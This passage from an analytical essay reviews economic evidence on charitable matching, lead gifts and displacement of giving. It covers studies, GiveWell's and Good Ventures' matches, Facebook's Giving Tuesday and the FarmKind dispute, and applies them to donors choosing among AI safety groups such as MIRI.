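The last row compares announcing a $2,500 gift with keeping quiet about it and asking only for the rest. Supporters gave 71 percent more when the club announced the gift, and their average donation was significantly larger. But the announcement also doubled the stated goal, and the first row shows that a higher goal raised donations by itself. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a wealthy backer from that of a more ambitious project.

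### Is the large gift a signal of quality?

Donors usually can't inspect a charity's work, but a large donor probably has more means and reason to do so. Economists say a large gift signals quality if it leads other donors to infer that the charity is good. Several experiments provide evidence on whether this is why lead gifts work.

Rondeau and List also ran a laboratory experiment with 240 students in groups of six. They gave each student $12 to keep or put into a shared fund. If the fund reached its goal, everybody received a payment whose size they knew in advance, so students could learn nothing about the fund's value from a large outside gift. Such gifts did not raise contributions, which averaged $7.53 with no outside gift, $6.84 with a challenge gift and $5.76 with a match. This fits the signal explanation, but the reason may be simpler, since students who saw half the goal already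 covered had less need to contribute.

In 2007 the opera tried a smaller lead gift of €12,000, writing to about 2,000 people it had not approached the year before. About 1.4 percent gave, compared with 3.5 percent when the lead gift was €60,000. Huck and colleagues offer this as tentative evidence that the size of the gift is what serves as a signal to donors. However, 3.7 percent of people gave in response to the 2006 letter that mentioned no large gift, so something besides the gift must have differed between the two years. Revealing that the 2007 donor belonged to the opera's highest circle of patrons made no clear difference.

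Naming the donor mattered much more for TechnoServe, an American charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2012) sent TechnoServe's appeal to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to this one. Everyone was offered a match of $2 for each $1. The letter told half of them that the matching money came from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and the other half that it came from an unnamed donor. Naming the foundation raised what people gave, not counting the match, from $0.34 to $0.49 per letter over three months, or 44 percent. The share of people who gave rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent.

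The gain came from people who had previously supported poverty charities, and the name had no detectable effect on the rest. In a separate survey of 1,000 American adults, donors to poverty charities were more likely than non-donors to know what causes the foundation supports, which is what one would expect if its reputation caused the gain. The difference persisted after the match ended, when 0.7 percent of those who had seen the name gave, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. If people had only been copying a famous couple, the effect might have faded sooner.

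Karlan and List acknowledge that other explanations are possible. People who give once are easier to persuade a second time, whatever prompted the first gift. Donors to poverty charities may also differ from other donors in ways besides their knowledge of the foundation.

Karlan and List also wrote to 52,988 past donors and offered some of them a match from the foundation. Checkbook giving was $0.28 per letter with the offer and $0.15 without it. Neither mailing simply announced that the foundation had given TechnoServe money, so the results don't show how much of the gain depended on the match. Karlan and List ask why a foundation should signal through matching grants when it could publicize the charities it thinks best.

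### Matches that start above a threshold

An ordinary match rewards a donor for money she was going to give anyway. Some designs avoid this by paying only if she gives more than she otherwise would. The opera's match on gifts above €50 was a crude version. It raised €4.18 per letter, more than the ordinary €1 match but less than the lead gift, though neither difference is statistically reliable. The threshold was probably too low, because most people who would have responded to a lead gift would have given more than €50 anyway, which made the offer an ordinary match for them.

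*Personalized fundraising* (Adena and Huck, 2022) tested a match that added a fixed sum to any gift that reached a threshold, which was set separately for each past donor. Unlike with an ordinary match, a smaller gift earned no bonus. The best threshold in the field experiment was about 75 percent above the past gift, so someone who gave €100 last time would have to give about €175 to trigger the extra money. Personal thresholds also worked better than a general one for new donors, whose likely gifts the charity had to guess from their characteristics. A charity needs good records to set personal thresholds, and a threshold that is too high leaves the donor with no incentive.

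Another design sends the matching money to a different project. Adena and Huck (2017), in *Matching donations without crowding out*, reason that a donor who wants one project to receive $100 then can't give $50 and rely on the match for the rest. The match may still reduce her own gift if she sees the two projects as substitutes. In their field experiment, matching donations to the same project partly crowded out donors' own gifts.

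Huck and colleagues' model supports a similar approach for a charity whose donor insists on a match. It predicts that adding €20 only to gifts of at least €50 would draw €4.65 per letter, the most of any matching scheme they list. But the model fitted worst for fixed bonuses like this one. The best listed scheme without a fixed bonus would add €0.50 for each €1 given above €50, drawing a predicted €4.48 per letter.

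### A funder that has already decided to give

Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, advise a charity that can use a large gift as it likes to announce the gift rather than use it as a match. If the donor will give only through a match, they advise the charity to accept, because a match still raises more than having no large gift. The funder sets these terms, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, makes both outright grants and conditional pledges.

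A funder that has already decided to support a group has little reason to make its gift conditional on a match. If other donors fall short, the group loses money the funder wanted it to have. If they claim the whole match, the best estimate from the opera is that they would have given more in response to a lead gift. At the opera's ratio, MIRI's supporters would have given about $2.2 million instead of $1.8 million if Tallinn's money had been unconditional, though the confidence interval runs from about $1.5 million to $3.2 million. Opera-goers giving €132 are also a doubtful guide to people who give thousands of dollars to an AI safety group.

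A lead gift can backfire if it makes other donations look unnecessary. The opera avoided this by explaining that €60,000 would not cover the project, and it could always use more money for more workshops. A group that announces that most of its fixed budget is covered may get a weaker response.

A match may also suit a funder with aims other than raising the most money. At the opera, 4.2 percent of people gave under the two ordinary matches combined, against 3.5 percent under the lead gift, a difference significant at the 10 percent level. Epperson and Reif note that past donors are more likely to give in future than people who have never given, so a group that wants more supporters might accept less money now. Huck and Rasul suggest that a match also lets an undecided funder learn from other people's judgment, by paying only if enough of them think the charity is worth supporting. This reason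 doesn't apply to a funder that has already decided.

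## Does matched giving come out of other giving?

A donor who gives an extra $100 because of a match must cut back elsewhere. She might spend less on herself, give less to the same charity next year, or give less to other charities. The charity running the match would record the same gift in each case. Any fall in her other gifts, now or later, is displacement. Her $100 is new money for AI safety if she would otherwise have spent it on clothes or given it to a hospital, but not if she would have given it to another AI safety group, or to the same group a year later.

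Most matching experiments can't detect whether matched gifts displace other giving, because the researchers saw only one charity's receipts for a few weeks or months. A few studies followed donors after a match ended, and one examined similar requests that had no match. Evidence on how other charities are affected comes mainly from studies of disasters, telethons and advertising.

### After the match ends

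Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed students at the University of Zurich for seven semesters. Each time they renewed their registration, students could tick a box to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund that makes cheap loans to students in difficulty, and another to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. For the winter semester of 2002/2003, the university told 600 randomly chosen students that an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both, a match of 25% or 50%.

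While the match lasted, the share of students giving to both funds rose from about 66 to 68 percent among those who got the offer and fell from about 69 to 66 percent among nearly 11,000 others. The gain came from students who had been giving to only one fund. Afterward, these students stopped giving altogether instead of going back to one fund. In the next semester, the share giving nothing was 4.1 percentage points higher among students who had got the offer than among the rest, compared with a gap of about one point before the experiment.

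| Semester | Effect of the offer on the average gift, Swiss francs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| During the match | +0.20 | 0.18 |
| One semester later | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| Two semesters later | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Three semesters later | −0.06 | 0.21 |

These estimates account for differences between individual students, who gave a little over 8 francs on average. Any one of the estimates could be due to chance. Over the four semesters, the offer lowered the average gift by about 0.05 francs per semester, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 percent below normal giving to 2.4 percent above it. The later losses therefore canceled the gain, but there is no good evidence that the match reduced the total students gave to the funds. The evidence that it reduced the number of donors is a little stronger (significant at the 10 percent level).

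Early giving doesn't fully explain the later drop, because students who had always given the full 12 francs, and so could not have given more during the match, also cut back. In the semester after the match they gave 10.6 francs on average, against 11.1 francs for similar students who never got the offer. Meier suggests that an incentive can make giving feel less voluntary, imply that few other people give, or lead donors to look for other charities that offer a match. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

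The match in Zurich also had little room to increase giving, as Meier acknowledges. Two thirds of students already gave the maximum, so a match could not lead them to give more.

Later studies disagree with Meier's and with one another. Karlan, List and Shafir's donors gave no more during the match but gave more in the six months after it, though that increase is not significant when the analysis uses the logarithm of gifts. On the German bus line, passengers who had seen a one-for-one match on carbon offsets kept buying more offsets on later trips, even after the company withdrew the match, but passengers who had seen a smaller or larger match did not. Bekkers (2015) matched gifts to health charities in an online survey and found no significant effect on the same people's donations to a tsunami appeal nine months later.

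Epperson and Reif, who collected these studies, call the results very mixed. A match can evidently form a habit of giving in one setting and weaken it in another. The bus company's result is encouraging for a charity with many small, frequent donors. The Zurich result is worrying for a charity that already gets regular gifts from most of its supporters, and an established AI safety group may be more like that charity.

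### Classroom requests with and without a match

On DonorsChoose, an American website, teachers ask the public to pay for classroom materials. Companies and foundations match gifts to requests that meet published criteria, such as the type of request. Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, used these criteria to test whether a match for one request takes money from other requests.

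Some requests got an extra $1 for each $1 given. For others, a partner offered to pay everything except the last $100. According to Epperson and Reif's summary, matching raised a request's chance of receiving a gift on a given day from 3 percent to about 3.8 percent. But on days when gifts arrived, donors gave less in total to matched requests than to unmatched ones, so their own giving to matched requests rose by only 2.8 percent.

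Meer found that a request received very slightly more when more of its competitors had a match. If matched requests were taking money from the rest, it should have received less. A request also did slightly better when more competitors had been matched over the previous sixty days, so he found no sign of a delayed loss.

Meer's is the field study closest to the choice AI safety donors face, with many similar causes side by side and a match on some of them. But displacement is less likely on this site than among AI safety groups because a classroom request has a fixed cost. With a one-for-one match, a request closes once donors have paid half, and they can then spend the other half elsewhere on the site. A research group that could always hire another person has no such stopping point. The data also cover only the site's own requests, so Meer could not have seen whether donors gave to a matched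 request instead of to a food bank.

### Disasters, telethons and advertising

Researchers who wanted to see all of a person's giving have mostly had to study something other than a match. For a 2017 working paper, Scharf and colleagues used records from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organization that offers accounts people donate from. The data cover 4.5 million gifts, dated to the day, from 107,559 donors to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. During that time, a committee of thirteen international aid charities launched six national disaster appeals.

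In the first five weeks of an appeal, gifts to the aid charities were nearly five times their usual level. Gifts to all other charities also rose 10 percent, then fell below normal. Over twenty weeks, other charities received as much as they would have without the appeal, and total giving was almost 7 percent higher. If the aid charities' gain had come entirely from other charities, gifts to those charities would have dropped by 4.5 percent, which is inconsistent with the data.

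The one exception was health charities, which received about 5 percent less over the twenty weeks. That loss could be due to chance, since health was one of six categories tested, but a sector-wide average can hide a loss in one category. Two annual telethons produced no such losses, and gifts to other charities rose without falling back.

The convenience of making two gifts at once doesn't seem to explain why a disaster appeal brings forward gifts to unrelated charities, since donors who gave to both types of charity were less likely than usual to do so on the same day. General publicity about giving can't explain the extra gifts either, because they came only from people who responded to disasters. The authors concluded that satisfaction from one gift can replace satisfaction from another, and satisfaction now can replace satisfaction later. Coauthor Sarah Smith gave a simpler explanation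 in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), an interview about the published paper. She said that thinking about disaster relief reminds people to give to other causes too.

These donors are a better guide to AI safety donors than most, because they give a lot. More than half were in the top tenth of British donors, and the average account holder gave £1,478 a year. But money paid into one of these accounts can only go to charity. Many wealthy Americans use a similar arrangement, the donor-advised fund, paying into an account at a charity and recommending grants from it later. A rise in gifts from either kind of account may be money already set aside for charity, paid out sooner. Giving returned to normal after twenty weeks and did not fall below it, but a large balance could take years to run down, so a drop could come later.

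Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, avoid that problem by using American tax records, which show people's total giving. From 2002 to 2017, 327 tornadoes each killed at least one person. Households in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path together gave about $2.2 million more for each death, with a standard error of $1.1 million. Deaths are a proxy for wider destruction, since each additional death was associated with about $18.5 million more in property damage.

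The tax records cover gifts to every registered charity, so the $2.2 million is already net of anything donors took from other causes that year. Charities located where these donors lived did not lose money either. Another version of the paper estimates the extra giving at over $1 million per death, and there Deryugina and Marx could reject the possibility that more than 16 percent of it came at those charities' expense. The records omit the roughly 70 percent of households that don't itemize deductions, but itemized gifts make up an estimated 84 percent of individual giving.

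Two other studies did find losses. Adena and Hager (2025), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postal codes to see Facebook videos for Save the Children or not. Save the Children received more, but the campaign drew some money away from similar charities. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose 34.9 percent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell 18.8 percent. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many dollars moved, but they suggest that counting only gifts to charities can miss displacement.

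Adena and Hager's is the only randomized experiment among these studies, and none of them involved a match. The disaster studies are also likely to make matching look better than it is, because a disaster gives people a new reason to give, while a match only changes the terms on which they can support existing work.

### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory results are less reassuring. Deryugina and Marx cite nine papers, including Filiz-Ozbay and Uler (2017), *Demand for Giving to Multiple Charities*, for the finding that incentives or opportunities to give to one charity reduce gifts to others. Null (2011) asked people to divide a limited sum among three similar charities with different matching rates. Epperson and Reif report that the rates affected the split, but people rarely gave everything to the charity with the highest rate.

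A donor who thought the three charities equally good and cared only about getting the most money to the cause would have moved all their giving to the matched one. Most people seem to have some loyalty to particular charities or some wish to spread their gifts, which limits how much money a match can divert from similar groups.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate displacement. Participants see the charities side by side and divide a small amount of money in one sitting, so the design almost guarantees that a larger gift to one charity leaves less for the rest. Outside the laboratory, people can fund a larger gift by cutting their other spending. The main dispute is whether they do, and Gee and Meer (2019) called the evidence "decidedly mixed" in their review.

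### Why similar charities are more exposed

Scharf and colleagues' model helps explain why a campaign can raise total giving and still hurt its neighbors. In the model, an appeal makes each dollar given to a charity more satisfying, which works like a cut in the price of satisfaction. Two numbers determine what happens next. The first, |γ|, measures how strongly the donor's appetite for giving as a whole responds to a lower price. The second, σ, measures how readily she swaps satisfaction from one charity for satisfaction from another. If the appealing charity gets a share f of her giving, the model implies that for each 1 percent cut in its price:

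percentage change in gifts to other charities = f × (|γ| − σ)

percentage change in total giving = f × (|γ| − 1)

Other charities lose donations when σ is larger than |γ|. This table uses invented values for a donor who gives a quarter of her donations to one AI safety group and the rest to others, with |γ| set at 1.2.

| How readily she swaps between groups (σ) | Gifts to the appealing group | Gifts to the other groups | Total giving |
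|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the groups feel quite different) | +0.05% | +0.05% | +0.05% |
| 3 (the groups feel much alike) | +1.55% | −0.45% | +0.05% |

Judging by the appealing group's accounts, the appeal looks about thirty times as successful when the groups feel alike to donors as when they feel different, but total giving rises by exactly the same amount in both cases. A campaign's success in a field of close substitutes may therefore be weak evidence that it brought in new money.

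The model was not built for matches, though a match also makes each dollar do more for a donor who cares about results. It assumes that |γ| is above 1, so total giving always rises in the model, and only data can show whether that assumption holds.

### Matches meant to move money

Some matches aim to move money from one charity to another. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, asked people to name their favorite charity, then offered a second one that experts had recommended as highly effective. Letting people split a gift between the two, instead of choosing one, raised gifts to the recommended charity by 76 percent. A match whose rate rose with the share given to the recommended charity raised those gifts by a further 55 percent.

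The researchers then built a public website, Giving Multiplier, on the same principle. It raised more than $1.5 million in 14 months. Some donors who care most about effectiveness chose to contribute to the matching fund, so the site's own donors could replenish it.

The 76 percent increase that Caviola and Greene found reflects where the gifts went, and most of the recommended charity's gain can come from money that would have gone to the donor's favorite. It isn't directly comparable to the 19 percent increase that Karlan and List found for an ordinary match, which was new giving to one charity.

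The website's effect also depends on what its visitors would have done otherwise. Suppose Dana plans to give $100 to an animal shelter. The site persuades her to split it equally with a malaria charity, and a match adds 20 percent to each half. The $20 in matching money comes from a donor who would otherwise have given it to the malaria charity.

| Invented example | Malaria charity gains | Shelter gains |
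|---|---|---|
| Dana would have given the shelter all $100 | +$40 | −$40 |
| Dana would have split her gift equally anyway | −$10 | +$10 |

In the first case, Dana moves $50 to the malaria charity, which also gets $10 of the matching money but loses the $20 it would have received directly. In the second, Dana's gift doesn't move, and the match only diverts $10 from the malaria charity to the shelter. Total giving is the same in both. The experiments can estimate the average shift because some participants weren't offered the option to split their gifts. The website's total doesn't show how much giving shifted, because some visitors may already have planned to support an effective charity.

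If an AI safety group were the recommended charity, money moved from an animal shelter would count as new money for AI safety, even though total charitable giving had not increased.

### Donors who choose among AI safety groups

If MIRI's supporters responded to the December 2025 match as Karlan and List's donors did, they gave the group roughly $0.3 million extra. Displacement reduces the value of that money to the field:

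donors' addition to the field = extra giving to the group × (1 − share taken from other AI safety gifts, now or later)

The field gained the full $0.3 million from donors if none of the extra came from other AI safety gifts, $0.15 million if half did, and nothing if all of it did. Nobody has measured this share for AI safety donors. The disaster and classroom studies would suggest a low share, and the laboratory studies would suggest a high one.

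There are good reasons to expect the share that comes out of other giving to be higher in AI safety than on DonorsChoose. The field is small, and its groups often ask the same readers for money in the same month. A donor who follows the field closely may set an annual amount before any group announces a match, and then decide only where to give it. People who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. For someone who treats the tenth as a ceiling, a match can only redirect money. If several groups offer matches in the same December, each may gain partly at the others' expense, and the gains they report would then add up to more than the field's total gain.

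On the other hand, many AI safety donors also support global health or animal welfare. If a match persuades them to shift more of a fixed budget to AI safety, all of the increase is new money for the field. Wealthy donors may also have no fixed budget and be able to draw on savings. Loyalty to particular groups matters too, since a person who feels strongly about MIRI's campaign for a halt may not see METR's tests of new models as a substitute.

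The effect of matches on the timing of gifts is harder to judge. Supporters of most groups know that matches tend to come at the end of the year, so some may delay gifts they would have made in the spring. A comparison that starts on the day a match is announced would count those delayed gifts as gains from the campaign. None of the studies above tested for this, though Meier's suggestion that donors come to look for matches is consistent with it.

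My best guess from this evidence is that a third to two thirds of matched giving comes out of other giving, which would mean MIRI's donors added $0.1 to $0.2 million to the field.

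## Would the matcher have given the money anyway?

Even if donors' extra gifts displace nothing, the matcher may have planned to give the charity the same sum regardless. GiveWell made an early version of this criticism in *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, from December 2011. Several donors were planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities that season, and GiveWell thought they would almost certainly agree to call those gifts a match. It expected a match to raise more money but declined to offer one, because telling people they could double their gift would have felt dishonest when the large gifts were coming anyway.

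GiveWell called such an offer illusory matching and described two real kinds. In coordination matching, a funder wants a particular project to happen and pays part of the cost only if others cover the rest, such as $100,000 once a charity has raised the other $900,000. Each $1 from other donors then brings in only about $0.11, and nothing if the total falls short. In influence matching, a funder commits to giving only as others give, to steer them toward a charity. GiveWell guessed that illusory matches were the norm because they are the easiest to arrange, but it had no data. One reader who often set up matches disagreed, saying that the charities would have received something from this donor anyway but that each successful match had led to a larger gift than planned.

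### Where unclaimed money goes

The effect of a donor's dollar depends on what the matcher plans to do with unclaimed money. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has criticized donation matching for years, listed ten such plans in *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* Six broader categories are enough to compare most offers.

Suppose a donor gives an AI safety group $100 that she would otherwise have spent on herself, and the gift qualifies for a match of $1 for each $1. If other donors will fill the match without her, the matcher pays the full amount either way. Her gift then adds $100 to the group, to AI safety and to charity as a whole, and the matcher's fallback plan makes no difference. If the match will fall short, her gift also moves $100 of the matcher's money:

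| Matcher's plan for unclaimed money | The group gains | AI safety gains | All charity gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the same group anyway | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Give it to a similar group | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Give it to the same group in a later year | $200 now, $100 in the long run | $200 now, $100 in the long run | $200 now, $100 in the long run |
| Give it to a different cause | $200 | $200 | $100 |
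| Keep it | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Destroy it | $200 | $200 | $200 |

A donor rarely knows whether a match will fill, so she has to weigh the two cases. If q is the chance that the match falls short, and s is the share of unclaimed money that would leave AI safety for good, then:

expected gain to the field per $1 given = 1 + m × q × s

If a campaign matches donations dollar for dollar, has a 20 percent chance of not using all its matching money, and the matcher would keep whatever is left, each $1 donated brings the field an expected $1.20. If the matcher would give 90 percent of the leftover money to other AI safety groups, the expected total is $1.02. Donors to popular campaigns have the least influence over how much the matcher gives, because those campaigns are the most likely to use all their matching money.

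The table takes the offer as given. To judge whether the match brought new money to the field, we have to ask what the matcher would have done without it, which can give a quite different answer. Suppose a funder who would have given a group $1.0 million outright instead offers it as a match and promises to spend any unclaimed money on personal purchases. If the match goes unfilled, each dollar that donors claim goes to the group instead of to the funder's personal spending. But if donors claim the full $1.0 million, the funder has given exactly what it would have given without the match, and if they claim $0.8 million, it has given $0.2 million less.

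In 2011, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, one of the donors behind its summer match made a similar offer, saying that "any leftover goes to partying". The donor asked on GiveWell's blog whether similar terms would make a match there genuine. GiveWell's cofounder Holden Karnofsky replied that this sounded like extortion. He argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such offers, funders would have no reason to make them and would give unconditionally instead.

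### The Good Ventures match for GiveDirectly

In December 2013 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, offered to match donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor households in Kenya and Uganda. It would match gifts dollar for dollar until the end of January, up to $100,000 per donor and $5 million in total. Good Ventures' *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013) described these as "true" matching funds because the foundation would pay only as others gave. The foundation also gave GiveDirectly $2 million unconditionally. It had considered waiting until January and topping up charities that missed their targets, but decided against it because a $1,000 gift from an individual would then have cut the foundation's own grant by $1,000.

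GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities* confirmed that any unclaimed matching money would not go to GiveDirectly. GiveWell's two founders had advised against the match because they thought Good Ventures would find better uses for the money later, but a colleague had advised in favor.

Without the match, Good Ventures would therefore probably have given the money in a later year. Kaufman considered a donor who gave $10 and drew $10 from the foundation. Without the gift, Good Ventures would have kept its $10 until it found something it considered about as good. The donor gained little from the match if they trusted the foundation's judgment, but a lot if they cared far more about people alive now than about future people, because the match got the foundation to spend sooner.

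Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's post, argued that committed donors should not use the match, since they would be using up money meant to attract new donors. He pointed to an offer the investor Peter Thiel had made the same year, which paid $3 for each $1 from people giving more than $5,000 for the first time and $1 for each $1 from everyone else.

According to GiveDirectly's *Good Ventures matching challenge* (2014), more than 4,000 people gave $5,019,543, which was $19,543 above the $5 million cap on the match. If everyone else would have given the same amount regardless, no gift smaller than $19,543 changed what Good Ventures paid, while the largest gift, $100,000, added about $80,000. But the total was within 0.4 percent of the cap, which suggests that people's gifts depended on what others gave. Some people probably gave near the end to complete the match, and they might have made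 up for a missing gift.

### What donors think a match means

Kuhn (2015), in *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching*, asked about 60 people to imagine matches offered by Good Ventures, by a friend, and by a Harvard effective altruism student group. In each case, about 38 of 57 people (67 percent) believed that the charity would receive the matching money only because of their gift. The rest split about evenly between thinking this was partly true and not true at all.

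These beliefs barely changed from one matcher to the next, although the real offers differed. Kuhn judged that the Good Ventures match depended on donors, but that the student group's anonymous backer would probably have given the money to charity anyway, at least partly to the same charities. The respondents may have assumed that a match is real, or they may have grown tired of repetitive questions and repeated their answers.

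Some donors would have given less without the incentive. Kuhn asked people how much they would give just before a match reached its limit and just after. The average answer fell by almost 40 percent for the friend's match, about 10 percent for the student group's and about 5 percent for Good Ventures', mostly because a few people said they would give much less. An illusory match would raise money from those few by misleading them.

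When asked how they would feel if they learned that a matcher would have paid regardless, 21 of 58 people chose 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 meant "very deceived", and 11 chose "not at all deceived". Kuhn warned that this question was very leading. The survey also used a small convenience sample, drawn from the sort of people who follow fundraisers for effective charities, and covered only hypothetical gifts. It is reasonable evidence that some careful donors take matching claims literally, but not of how many donors in general do.

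### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

People in this debate use "counterfactual" to mean either that the matcher acted differently because of the donor or that more good resulted. Good Ventures' match for GiveDirectly was counterfactual in the first sense, because the foundation would otherwise have kept the money for later. A donor who agreed with the foundation about its later options would think the match did little extra good, making it barely counterfactual in the second sense.

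The matcher's money is new to AI safety only if the match moves it there from somewhere else. A matcher whose priorities differ from its donors' can honestly offer such a match. Suppose a funder thinks AI safety and global health are equally good causes and would otherwise split $1.0 million evenly between them, but instead lets donors to either cause claim the money. Someone who cares only about AI safety should take the offer seriously, because any dollar that AI safety donors leave unclaimed may go to global health, but someone who shares the funder's indifference has no reason to. If AI safety donors claim $0.7 million, the field gains $0.2 million, since it would have received $0.5 million anyway. Brian Tomasik, another commenter on GiveWell's 2011 post, thought this kind of match was more like a tie-breaker than an ultimatum.

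### GiveWell's own matches

GiveWell began offering matches itself in 2019. As it explained in *We're offering matching funds to new donors via podcasts. Here's why* (2019), it would match up to $1,000 per person, dollar for dollar, for first-time donors who had heard its podcast advertisements. It mainly wanted to learn which advertisements worked, and the match gave listeners a reason to donate through a web page set up for each podcast. GiveWell chose a matcher who it felt confident would not otherwise have funded its operations that year. GiveWell reported that four donors ultimately put up $250,000 and that 740 new donors claimed all of it, about $340 each.

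When GiveWell decided in 2020 to run matches regularly, it planned to look at potential matchers' past giving, tell them it wanted only money they would not have given otherwise, and either return unclaimed funds or ask the matcher to wait and pay only what donors had claimed. It expected these checks to become harder over time, because donors might hold back ordinary gifts until the next chance to be a matcher.

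Kaufman (2021), in *GiveWell Donation Matching*, wrote that he was disappointed and thought GiveWell was essentially taking the matchers' word. He suggested that GiveWell could turn down a fraction of the money offered and check that the donors didn't spend it on something similarly good. Richard Yetter Chappell commented on GiveWell's plan that even a true match may bring no benefit if the matcher would otherwise have supported a comparably effective charity. GiveWell acknowledged in its reply that, even in conversation with donors, it was hard to find out what other charities they would have funded.

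Unclaimed money now stays in a pool for future matching campaigns, according to GiveWell's donation page, updated in September 2026. A new donor who claims $500 from the pool therefore mostly affects when GiveWell spends the money, because a later donor could have claimed it instead. GiveWell's case that the money is new now depends on the matchers' decision to pay into the pool, which they made before the new donor arrived.

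### Facebook's match on Giving Tuesday

From 2016 to 2021, Facebook matched gifts made through its website on Giving Tuesday, an annual day for charity after American Thanksgiving. Any registered American charity could take part. In 2017, volunteers started EA Giving Tuesday to help donors claim as much of this money as possible for charities that the effective altruism movement supports. That year's match ran out in 86 seconds. By 2020, Facebook was matching only the first $2 million in full, which ran out in two seconds, and adding just 10 percent to later gifts. The organizers built a simulator so that donors could practice, and anyone giving the maximum of $20,000 had to submit donations from eight browser tabs.

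| Year | Donors in the project gave | Facebook added | Facebook's money as a share of gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $379,000 | $48,000 | 13% |
| 2018 | $719,000 | $469,000 | 65% |
| 2019 | $1.1 million | $563,000 | 52% |
| 2020 | $1.6 million | $412,000 | 25% |
| 2021 | $1.4 million | $411,000 | 29% |

The figures for 2021 come from *EA Giving Tuesday will likely hibernate in 2022*. Over the five years, the donors directed about $1.9 million of Facebook's money. They changed which charities received it but not how much Facebook gave, because other people would have used up the matching funds within seconds or hours anyway.

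In an ordinary match for one charity, a donor moves none of the matcher's money if the match will fill without her. But Facebook's match was valuable to these donors because the pool was certain to run out, so almost every dollar they claimed would otherwise have gone to a charity they thought much less effective. Kaufman had this case in mind when he loosened his definition of "counterfactual" in July 2026. Any of the money that reached AI safety groups was new to the field, although it added nothing to charity as a whole.

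The opportunity ended in 2022, when Meta announced in *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season* that it would instead match people who signed up for monthly donations, up to $100 each. That left little for large donors to claim, and the project stopped.

### The dispute over FarmKind

FarmKind, a website launched in 2024 to raise money for charities that fight factory farming, invites people to split a gift between their favorite charity and one it recommends. It then adds a bonus to both from a fund that other donors have already paid into. Giving Multiplier works much the same way.

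*FarmKind's Illusory Offer* (Kaufman, 2024) illustrates its objection with a simplified example. Someone has $30 that will go to charity A, his favorite, unless you accept his offer. If you give $75 to A and $75 to B, your favorite, he will split the $30 equally between them. Each charity then receives $90. But A would have received $30 anyway, so your $150 gave B an extra $90 and A an extra $60. You could have ignored the offer and given them those amounts yourself. Kaufman considered it misleading to present this as a match, and wanted effective altruist organizations to stop setting up matches altogether.

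One of FarmKind's two staff members replied in *My reflections on 5 criticisms of FarmKind's bonus system* that the site avoids the word "matching" and never promises that a favorite charity will receive more than the donor's whole payment. Donors also tick a box confirming that they know others have prepaid the bonus. Part of the bonus goes to the favorite charity, and the donor chooses which recommended charity gets the rest.

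FarmKind conceded that a donation does not directly affect the total bonus money given, because its recommended charities would get the fund's balance if the site closed. But it argued that claiming bonuses drains the fund and encourages supporters to refill it, just as buying a chicken a grocer has already stocked leads the grocer to order more next time. FarmKind also accepted that some people who skim the site will misunderstand their effect, and that it had invited both donors and the fund's supporters to take credit for the same impact.

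Kaufman's arithmetic is right, so the case for FarmKind depends on the refilling effect and on whether the offer persuades people to give more to its recommended charities. FarmKind did not estimate how much each bonus dollar claimed adds to the fund. A commenter suggested a good test of whether FarmKind's descriptions are fair, which is to imagine that a similar site for opera had obtained your favorite charity's donor list. If you would worry about losing donations to opera, you probably don't see the bonus as a gain for your charity.

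### Locking the money away

*A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposed a way to guarantee that a match is real. A funder would lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically under fixed rules. The contract would send the money to the charity if other donors matched it in time, and destroy it if they didn't.

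The risk is easy to calculate. Suppose donors claim a locked dollar with probability P, and a share n of what they give to claim it is money the charity would not otherwise have received. The contract beats an outright gift if:

P × (1 + n) > 1

If all the donors' money is new, the funder needs a better than 50 percent chance of success, which is the figure in the proposal. But Karlan and List's results suggest that only about 15 cents of each dollar donated under a match is new. At that rate, the chance has to exceed 87 percent, and even if success is certain, the funder gains only $0.15 for each dollar locked. Donors might respond more strongly to a guarantee than to an ordinary match, though no one has tested this.

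The guarantee has a loophole too. Suppose a funder plans to give a charity $100,000 and locks up $50,000 of it for the match. If the public gives $50,000, the funder sends its other $50,000 separately. If the public gives nothing, the funder can donate the other $50,000 anonymously to trigger its own match. The charity receives the funder's $100,000 either way. The proposer accepted this objection and suggested requiring donors to identify themselves. Other commenters compared the scheme to holding a donation hostage.

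A reader of GiveWell's blog had proposed a gentler version in 2020. The matcher would pay into an account held by a third party, and any unclaimed money would go to a different charity agreed in advance, such as the United Way. Only gifts larger than a donor's biggest in the previous three years would count. This would address whether the matcher and the donors would have given anyway, without destroying any money. But an AI safety funder would have to let unclaimed money leave the field, which it has strong reason to avoid.

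### What a charity can honestly claim

The UK Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) sets general standards that apply to matches. Fundraisers must not mislead donors, including by leaving out information, and must have appropriate evidence before making any direct or implied claim that people are likely to take literally. The code is not legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the rules.

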